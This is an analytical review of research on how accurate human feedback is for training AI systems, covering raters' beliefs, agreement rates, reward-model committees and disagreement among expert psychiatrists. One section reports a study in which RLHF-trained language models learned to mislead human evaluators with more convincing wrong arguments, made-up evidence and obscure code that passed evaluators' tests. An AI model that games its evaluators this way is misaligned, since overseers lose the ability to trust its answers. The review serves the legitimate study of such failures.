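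Participants first saw pictures of dry grass and of ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to maps that looked like one or the other. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the cliff edge and on a route away from it. They also drew a route of their own. These answers provided a baseline.

Next came the manipulation. Each participant read, again by random assignment, either that the ground was stable and cliff edges were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both texts described the ground and gave no advice on which route to choose, because the researchers wanted to avoid participants simply following orders. Participants then rated the risk of slipping again and played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

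| Game | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked one of two routes, one drawn from each policy with some noise |
| Correction | Dragged points on a planned route to change it |
| Off switch | Placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped the planned route and made the agent plan again from there |

The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, so participants could not find out whether the instructions were right.

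The researchers scored feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the two policies. Let d₁ be the average distance from the stable-ground routes and d₂ the average distance from the slippery-ground routes, measured in a way that allows for routes of different lengths. A straight route and one that hugs the perimeter are 125 units apart, and the score is

½ × [d₁ + (125 − d₂)]

A participant whose routes average 100 units from the stable-ground routes and 25 units from the slippery-ground routes scores 100. If those distances are reversed, the participant scores 25. Higher scores therefore mean more cautious feedback.

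### How much of the effect ran through belief

Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an instruction into a part that works through a measured belief and a part that doesn't. They first estimated how much the instruction changed the perceived risk of slipping at the edge (a), then how much feedback varied with perceived risk among people who had read the same instruction (b). The product, a × b, is the indirect effect, and the rest of the instruction's effect is the direct effect. The figures below are in standard deviations and compare the "stable" instruction with the "slippery" one, so a negative effect on feedback means less caution.

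| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on perceived risk (a) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived risk on feedback (b) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Direct effect | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to about one standard deviation on each kind of map, a large shift for a few lines of text. Perceived risk mediated roughly 55 per cent of that total on the grass maps and a third on the ice maps.

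The total effect is the most secure result because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They did not assign perceived risk at random, so the split between the direct effect and the effect through perceived risk is less certain. A generally timid person might rate the edge as dangerous and also choose long routes, and the baseline measures remove only part of that influence. The split could also be wrong in the other direction, because one answer on a five-point scale is a rough measure of belief, and some of the direct effect may be belief that the question did not measure. Some of the direct effect may also come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

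The analysis found no significant difference between the three games in how instructions or perceived risk affected feedback. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from, say, comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem. They are likely right, since a person who fears the edge will probably avoid it in any game. But only about half the participants saw each kind of map, so the trial could have missed moderate differences. They also found that the indirect effect was consistent across grass and ice, but the trial could have missed a moderate difference there too. The estimated difference was 0.27, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.64.

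The trial also shows why a match rate depends on the oracle's beliefs. A participant who reads that the ground is slippery and picks the detour agrees with the slippery-ground oracle but not the stable-ground one. Half the participants would look inaccurate against either oracle even if each reasoned perfectly from what they had read. Averaging over more people would not help if they had all read the same false description.

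About 97 per cent of the participants were from Arizona State University, most of them undergraduates, and the average age was 20. About 71 per cent had little or no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning, so most were lay supervisors in that sense. Participants had to pass a comprehension check, and the researchers replaced those who dropped out. People who read carefully may respond more strongly to an instruction than typical crowd workers do.

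More importantly, the trial measured feedback but did not train an agent on it. It shows that a false belief changes what people choose, as in the shortcut example, but not that the learner then draws the wrong conclusion. Training a separate agent on each group's feedback would have shown how much the difference matters. The two descriptions were also extreme opposites, and real misunderstandings are usually subtler.

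### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A person who understands the task perfectly may still misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the trained car is a mediocre driver, a person who preferred the cliff road has taught it to take a route where it might drive off the edge.

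They compare three models of what a person looks at when choosing between two clips. In the first, the person adds up the rewards in each clip, as a total-reward oracle does. In the second, the person judges each action by its advantage, assuming that the agent will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third, in which the person judges the advantage on the assumption that the agent will act as they believe it can. The total reward R(A) in the Bradley-Terry formula then gives way to

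G(A) = Σ γᵗ · advantage of the action at step t, under the believed policy

where γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. This is still a Boltzmann model, but it now contains a belief as well as a rationality parameter, so it can describe people who consistently prefer the "wrong" clip. For language models, the choice between models of preference matters less. As *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out, most of that work treats each answer as a single step, which makes the differences largely disappear.

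Dandekar and colleagues illustrate their model with a small decision problem. A safe first move leads to 0 points. A risky first move leads to a second choice, where one option wins 10 points and the other loses 10. The person compares clips that show only the two first moves. Neither clip contains any reward, so an oracle that compares total reward would rate them equal. If the agent makes the losing choice with probability p, the risky move is worth 10 − 20p points on average, so it is better only when p is below one half. If the person thinks p is 0.1 but it is actually 0.7 for the trained agent, they recommend the risky move expecting an average of 8 points, when it is really worth −4. The person can also underestimate the agent. If p is actually 0.2 but the person thinks it is 0.6, the agent learns to play safe and misses an average of 6 points.

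### A limit on the damage

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on what a wrong belief can cost. Their standard of comparison is the best policy the agent could learn from a fixed set of clip pairs if someone chose every label with that aim. An ideal belief is one that leads a person to give those labels. If the person's estimate of one move's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

return with the person's labels ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

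The proof assumes single-step clips, labels without random error and an agent that follows every preference. Under these assumptions, a wrong belief does harm only if it is large enough to make a worse move look best. The chosen move is then at most δ worse than the right one, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for an agent that keeps returning to the same situation.

The limit can be far above the actual loss. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent always makes the losing choice after the risky move, while the person expects it always to win. With the later reward discounted once, the risky move is worth −9 and the person thinks it is worth 9, so δ is 18 and the limit is 180 points. The actual loss is 9. An intermediate step of the proof accounts for how often the agent visits the situation and gives a limit of 18, since the agent makes this choice only once. The result is less useful for predicting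 a score than for showing which mistakes to worry about, namely large ones in important, frequently visited situations.

The theory also suggests that an oracle based on perfect play may not be the best possible teacher. People should assume perfect play if labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, but that assumption can produce a worse policy when labels or the agent are limited. The students in the study by Sahni and colleagues who preferred the route away from the pits may have had this in mind.

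Dandekar and colleagues varied how far a simulated labeller's belief was from the ideal one. Agents typically did best when the belief was closest to the ideal, and it was often a mistake for the labeller to assume a perfect agent. The simulated labellers were built to follow the proposed model, so the results show what would happen if people chose this way but don't test whether they do.

To address that question, Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change what people believed about the agent's abilities. They report a statistically significant change in people's preferences. They take this as a sign that people judging a clip may think of how the agent seems to behave now, of similar agents they have known, or of the best they think such an agent could do, rather than of a perfect agent. An effect of priming indicates that beliefs about an agent can influence labels, but doesn't by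 itself show whether people normally expect too much or too little.

### Whether instruction can repair the error

Both studies changed people's feedback by changing what they believed, which suggests that accurate information could correct mistaken feedback. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, the closest test of this was to show one group ice and then have them read that the ground was stable. Their feedback was about one standard deviation less cautious than that of people who saw ice and read that it was slippery. But no group saw ice and read nothing, so the trial can't show whether telling people the truth brings their feedback closer to an oracle's than telling them nothing would. The priming in the study by Dandekar and colleagues also changed people's preferences, but not necessarily for the better.

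Instruction also doesn't fully replace earlier beliefs. In the trial, people who had seen the edge as more dangerous before reading the text still tended to see it that way afterwards, on both kinds of map. A false description would presumably work as well as a true one, so a developer who misunderstands the environment could pass that mistake on to every labeller.

It is harder to know what to tell people about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues suggest matching labellers' beliefs to the agent's abilities, but the abilities that matter are those the agent will have after training, which nobody knows while people are still labelling. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* faces a similar obstacle. Its first intervention gives people the information they need to choose as the learner's model assumes. Because this requires knowing the reward function, the paper calls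 the intervention a proof of concept.

Letting people watch the agent might correct some beliefs without any instruction. Shaheen and colleagues doubt this would always work, because a nervous supervisor may stop the agent every time it approaches the edge and so never see that the edge is safe. People may also dismiss a safe crossing as luck.

A more modest step is to measure teachers' beliefs. The trial's question about the risk of slipping took little time to answer, and the answers predicted feedback even among people who had read the same instruction. A developer could ask a few such questions before collecting labels and correct any misunderstandings they reveal. Adding the answers to the learner's model of the teacher would also help to distinguish a fear of ice from a dislike of edges.

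## Lay raters of language-model answers

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote a test pair of chatbot replies to a user who asks how US presidential elections work. In one, the chatbot says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and cites a government website, but it gives the total number of electors as 270. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) discuss the pair in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and count the admission of ignorance as the better reply. No reward function settles which reply is better, so the meaning of a lay rater's mismatch with an ideal teacher depends on the reference that researchers pick.

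### Substitutes for an oracle

| Reference | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | The rater applies the developer's standard | Whether the standard is a good one |
| Subject experts | The rater reaches a specialist's verdict | Whom to follow when specialists differ |
| A checkable answer | The rater recognises a correct answer or a working program | Tone, usefulness and anything else without an answer key |
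| A panel of reward models | The label resembles the judgements that the models learned from | Whether those judgements were right |

Whether a mismatch is an error also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on preference labels. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to label, and then their labels should be checked against the designers' own. They may provide evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to help decide how the system behaves, in which case disagreeing with a researcher is not an error.

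A single preference label mixes questions of fact, such as the number of electors, with questions on which people can reasonably differ, such as whether an honest "I don't know" is more useful than a partly wrong explanation. Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate questions, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports higher agreement from doing so. Crowd workers who gave one overall preference agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time. When workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers.

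### Early agreement figures

Three projects from 2020 to 2022 produced some of the best-known agreement figures, but they measured different things.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked contractors to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained the contractors to apply that definition. New contractors practised on shared examples, and were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The researchers gave the contractors detailed instructions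 and answered their questions in a chat room. Bai and colleagues gave much less guidance. Their crowd workers chatted with a model, picked the better of two replies at each turn, and largely used their own idea of what was helpful or harmful.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Trained contractors with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
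| Instructions, 2022 | Contractors who produced the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| Instructions, 2022 | A separate, unscreened group, with one another | 77.3% |
| Chat, 2022 | Crowd workers with researchers | About 63% |

Only the figures of 77 and 63 per cent measure raters against a reference. They suggest that training brings raters' judgements closer to those of researchers, but the tasks differed too. People probably agree more easily on the better summary of a short post than on the better reply in an open-ended chat. The 63 per cent figure also comes from only about 320 examples, so its margin of error is about five points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually poor.

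The highest possible agreement on these comparisons can be well below 100 per cent. Suppose the researchers in the summary project would settle on one answer for each pair if they discussed it, and each finds that answer 84 per cent of the time when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, two researchers agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 per cent, of pairs, which is the observed figure. A contractor who always found the right answer would match a single researcher on only 84 per cent of pairs, so the contractors' 77 per cent is close to the maximum under these assumptions. Researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

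Agreement also varied by contractor and comparison, from about 65 per cent for the least proficient contractors on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, so at least some of the disagreement was random error.

In the project by Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened contractors agreed with one another more than contractors who had passed a screening test, but this doesn't mean that their labels were better. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models, so the same choice could be right at one stage and wrong at the other.

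Later figures fall in a similar range. In *RMB* (2024), students given a list of features to consider for each question agreed on 70 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 86 per cent of harmlessness judgements. Raters' preferences also depend on how they are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same pair in 60 per cent of comparisons, both for people and for AI raters. Some of this disagreement may come from equal ratings, which can't match a ranking that puts one answer first.

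### A committee of reward models

Researchers can't relabel a large dataset by hand, so some have checked labels with reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this for Anthropic-HH, the public dataset of preference labels from the project by Bai and colleagues. They scored both answers in each pair with eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of such models. They then counted how many models gave the higher score to the answer the crowd worker preferred.

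| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

Together, the first two rows show that most of the committee disagreed with 25.77 per cent of the labels. The paper's main claim, that over a quarter of the dataset shows low or no agreement with the models, comes from this figure. A four-four split counts as high agreement.

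Yeh and colleagues describe the models as idealised evaluators and argue that a committee reduces the biases of any single one. A committee does this best when its models make different mistakes, but these models have a lot in common. All but one build on the Llama or Mistral language models, and at least six learned from the same dataset, UltraFeedback. At least five learned partly from Anthropic-HH itself, which probably made them more likely to agree with its labels, including the bad ones. If crowd workers tended to prefer fluent but wrong answers like the one about the election, models trained on their labels could share that preference, and their agreement would then reflect a shared error.

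The models also make many mistakes on their own test. Their overall scores ranged from 76.9 to 89.0 per cent, but on the difficult chat comparisons they ranged from 50.7 to 76.8 per cent, with the weakest model barely better than guessing.

A small check with people gives better evidence for the committee. Yeh and colleagues took 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three annotators judge them and explain their choices. The annotators could also say both answers were good or both bad. The more models supported the original label, the more often the annotators supported it. When all eight models rejected a label, the annotators often did as well. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The crowd worker had preferred a reply suggesting that the user ask the dog to one suggesting a bed and toys.

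The researchers then sorted the problem cases by cause:

| Cause | Every model and most annotators opposed the label | Most annotators called both answers bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
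| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Clear mistakes are the majority only among the labels that every model rejected. Even if the 64 per cent applied to that whole group, those mistakes would make up about 4.6 per cent of the dataset. There may be more mistakes among labels that one to three models supported, but much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from taste, differing standards or pairs in which neither answer was good. A committee can therefore identify labels worth checking, but its 25 per cent figure isn't an error rate for crowd workers.

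Yeh and colleagues partly blame the lack of a "both are bad" option, which forces raters to choose at random. However, crowd workers could rate the strength of their preference, and Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons rated above the weakest level, which should have removed some of the forced choices.

The researchers also trained language models on a cleaned version of the dataset. They reversed the labels that every model on the committee rejected and dropped the harmlessness pairs that only one to three models supported. GPT-4o, another language model, judged that the model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original labels on 77 of 100 test prompts. A separate reward model gave average scores of 5.30 to the original version, 7.32 to the cleaned one, and 7.40 to a version in which the researchers reversed every label that most of the committee opposed.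 These tests show that other models rate the results of training on the committee's choices higher, but human raters might not.

In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot answers for how well they supported the user's own choices, with about five ratings per answer. The researchers compared the workers' ratings with those of o3, an OpenAI model, using a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The model scored 0.583 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. So o3 was closer to the average opinion than a typical worker was, but the average opinion could be wrong. The researchers read through cases where the workers and o3 disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers may have known too little or spent too little time, but their comparison can't separate these explanations.

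### Wrong answers that look right

With an answer key, researchers don't have to choose whose opinion to trust. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used answer keys to test how well people judge a language model's answers before and after RLHF. They were concerned that training could increase approval without making more answers correct, because the reward is modeled on people's approval and people approve of some wrong answers.

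In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picked one of two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers about passages. All were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. No evaluator in either group saw the same question twice or knew whether an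 answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried training with two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
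|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the increase. In the top row, evaluators were wrong more often than chance, which suggests systematic error.

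The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But three minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so evaluators had to rely on searching it and on the model's argument.

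The wrong answers were harder to spot after training. The model's arguments for them had sometimes been inconsistent or irrelevant, but they became more coherent, and evaluators found the made-up evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became more complex and harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

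Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often with their wrong ones, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The programming reward came from simple tests rather than people's judgements. The researchers chose it because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few such tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The reward is a reasonable stand-in for human feedback, but the result directly shows the effect of training on weak tests, and only indirectly the effect of training on human feedback.

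The evaluators had relevant skills and practised beforehand, so they were not typical lay raters. Wen and colleagues note that feedback for chatbots often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. Such users would probably miss more errors, though the study didn't test this. It also used small models, with about seven billion parameters each.

A rater's accuracy may be considerably higher on a model's answers before RLHF than after it, so a developer has to measure it again as training goes on.

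### Questions that need a specialist

The evaluators in the reading task could have found the answer with more time, but on some questions even plenty of time isn't enough. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts got 34 per cent right, after spending more than 30 minutes on average per question with full use of the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after a correction for problems the experts identified in hindsight.

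GPQA tests whether people can answer questions, while raters judge existing answers, but GPQA scores can be used to estimate roughly how well people would do as raters. If the non-experts either knew the answer or guessed at random, their score of 34 per cent implies that they knew about 12 per cent of the answers. Shown one right and one wrong answer, they would know the right one 12 per cent of the time and guess it in half of the remaining 88 per cent of cases, for a match rate of 56 per cent. The same calculation gives the specialists about 77 per cent. If the answers included explanations, these could help raters, or mislead them as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

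Language models now score far higher than either group did. Most developers test them on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 per cent, a second configuration of Astra next, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3 per cent. The human scores of 65 and 34 per cent on the same page are for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection guaranteed those specialists a score of 100 per cent and non-experts a low one, so the human scores can't be compared fairly with the models' scores.

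A score of 96.3 per cent means that the model gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. A lay rater who approved every answer would have a match rate of 96 per cent but would catch none of these mistakes, so the developer would get no useful feedback. The rater could instead work out each answer and object whenever it differed from the model's, but that feedback would not be useful either. Even with the 34 per cent accuracy from the full set, which is probably generous for Diamond, the rater would object to about 64 correct answers and only about three wrong ones of every 100 answers.

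### Ignorance, inattention and style

A match rate combines errors that need different remedies. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Checking an address takes one click and no expertise, so the workers were inattentive or simply didn't check, and Bai and colleagues hadn't expected them to check much. Clearer instructions or more time might fix this. The non-experts on GPQA already had time and a search engine but lacked knowledge.

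An answer's style can mislead raters even when they are asked directly about factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models produce answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness distorted raters' perception of how many factual errors it contained. Raters' overall preferences also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive.

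A preference for longer answers is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may be more useful. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than people had written for the same posts. Adjusting for length reduced the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries by about five percentage points, but they still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

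The same project also shows that a reward model can exaggerate a preference for length. Contractors made small edits to improve summaries, and then other people and reward models compared the edited versions with the originals. People preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time overall and 76.4 per cent when the edit shortened the summary. For the larger reward model, the figures were 82.8 and 62.6 per cent. Edits that shortened the summary may have been less obvious improvements, which could explain the drop among people, but the reward model's drop was more than twice as large. Some of raters' apparent preference for length may therefore come from the reward model trained on their judgments.

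A reward model can also be more accurate than individual people, because fitting it to many labels averages out random errors. Bai and colleagues trained one on crowd labels, and it chose the right answer in 86 per cent of a set of comparisons that researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People in another project averaged 75 per cent on the same set. But the model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance, as in the election example. The researchers had written the misleading election answer, and it probably looked unlike anything in the training data, so the crowd's preferences may be only partly to blame.

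A developer could find out why a rater prefers the fluent election answer by changing one thing at a time. If the rater changes her mind when prompted to check the number of electors, she hadn't been paying enough attention. If she checks but can't tell which source to believe, she lacks knowledge, and giving her the correct number should help. If she knows the number is wrong and still prefers the fluent answer, the developer could rewrite that answer in a plain, hesitant tone. If her preference then changes, that would indicate that style had influenced her. If it doesn't, she may think a partly wrong explanation is more useful than none.

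## Questions on which experts also disagree

If a rater knows that the fluent election answer gives a wrong number and still prefers it, she disagrees with the researchers about what makes a reply useful. Her choice is an error only if the researchers are right, and on some questions even specialists disagree.

### Facts, ambiguous questions and values

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the highest safe dose of a medicine is double the real figure, and a rater approves the reply. The rater is wrong, no matter how many other people also approve it. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of an objective matter, where raters provide evidence and developers should prefer raters who know the subject.

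Other disagreements arise because a question has more than one meaning. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two raters who agree on the history may still disagree on the answer, with one accepting only "1957" and the other only "1963". The disagreement would probably disappear if the question named the event. An oracle that accepts a single date therefore tests whether raters read the question as its author did.

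Experts with different values can still disagree when they have better information and a clearer question. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed psychiatrists who had rated chatbots' replies to people with mental-health problems. One gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Research on how users react to such reminders might change either psychiatrist's mind, but they could accept the same findings and still weigh the risks differently.

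### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users whose problems ranged from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts. They collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience, rated every reply on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

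The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from chance. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Marks run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Quality | ICC | Average mark, A | Average mark, B | Average mark, C |
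|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

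Agreement was poor on all eight, perhaps partly because most replies were fairly good. When nearly every mark is a 4 or a 5, the ICC can be low because the replies differ so little, just as kappa can be low when almost every label is "correct". This version of the ICC also falls when one rater consistently marks lower than the others, even if all three rank the replies in the same order.

To compare topics, the researchers calculated the average distance of the three marks from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, this average distance is 0.44.

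| What a bad reply might do | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Go along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
| Support continued drug or alcohol use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
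| Punish behaviour typical of ADHD | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although their table shows slightly more on replies about hallucinations. The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is 0.137, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The interval probably overstates how certain that gap is, because it compares a topic near the top of the list with the one at the bottom, with only 36 replies on each. Still, the psychiatrists clearly didn't agree more on the most dangerous topics, where a developer most needs a reliable reference.

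### Clinical outlook or an unclear scale

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because their clinical outlooks differed, not because they were careless. A gave a higher mark than C in 52 per cent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 per cent, which is too lopsided for random error. In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, B whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The researchers doubt that longer training would help, since it might just pressure experts into conforming.

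C's marks for boundaries closely match C's explanation of them. C wanted an explicit reminder, said that few replies gave one, and marked 332 of the 360 replies as a 2. A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The wording of the scale may have created some of this gap. A 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral to a professional where needed. Neither description fitted a reply that referred the user to a doctor but never mentioned being an AI. C seems to have marked such replies for the missing reminder, and A for the referral. If reminders and referrals had been marked on separate scales, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what each reply contained and differed only on how much a reminder matters.

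Some of the other evidence for a clinical outlook is weaker. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the replies as both the least adequate and the most harmful, which they treat as a sign of a coherent philosophy. But on their scale, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the *least* harm. They also report a negative Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, for boundaries, and say this is because when one rater marked high, the others marked low. A constant gap between raters would also make alpha negative. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha for those two would be about −1, even though neither rater's marks depended on the reply.

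No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often each would have agreed with their own earlier ratings. The interviews came after the ratings, so some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be ones they thought of later. The study does show that three qualified people, trained together on the same scales, can produce very different labels.

### One expert as the oracle

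If a developer used one of these psychiatrists as the oracle to check lay raters' marks for boundaries, the match rate would depend mainly on which psychiatrist the developer chose. A rater who gave every reply a 2 without reading it would match C on 92 per cent of the replies and A on none. One who gave every reply a 4 would match A on 47 per cent and C on 8 per cent at most.

Averaging the experts' scores may not solve the problem. The midpoint between A's and C's averages is about 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer and slightly pushy advice. Perhaps neither psychiatrist would describe the typical reply that way, and Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. Their objection is weaker when a reward model needs only the ranking of replies, because adding a point to all of C's marks wouldn't change C's ranking. The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they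 had compared replies in pairs, but they didn't do that in this study.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much experts agree on each quality, and ask experts to describe their outlook before they start. They also suggest that a system should act more cautiously, or hand over to a person, on topics where experts disagree. A single expert can still be a good reference for some questions, such as a dose or a diagnosis with clear criteria, but a developer needs labels from more than one expert to find out which questions those are.

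### An error or a vote

Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants from raters. Imagine that a chatbot's designers prefer replies without a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, while a rater prefers replies with one. Under the roles that Coyne distinguishes, the same label has quite different consequences:

| The rater's role | Who should do the rating | What this disagreement means | What the designers should do |
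|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to choose as the designers would | The rater made an error | Overrule the rater |
| Giving evidence about a fact, such as whether reminders help users | People who know the subject | Either side may be wrong | Treat the label as a reason to reconsider |
| Giving evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what the public thinks | Opinion is divided | Record the share on each side |
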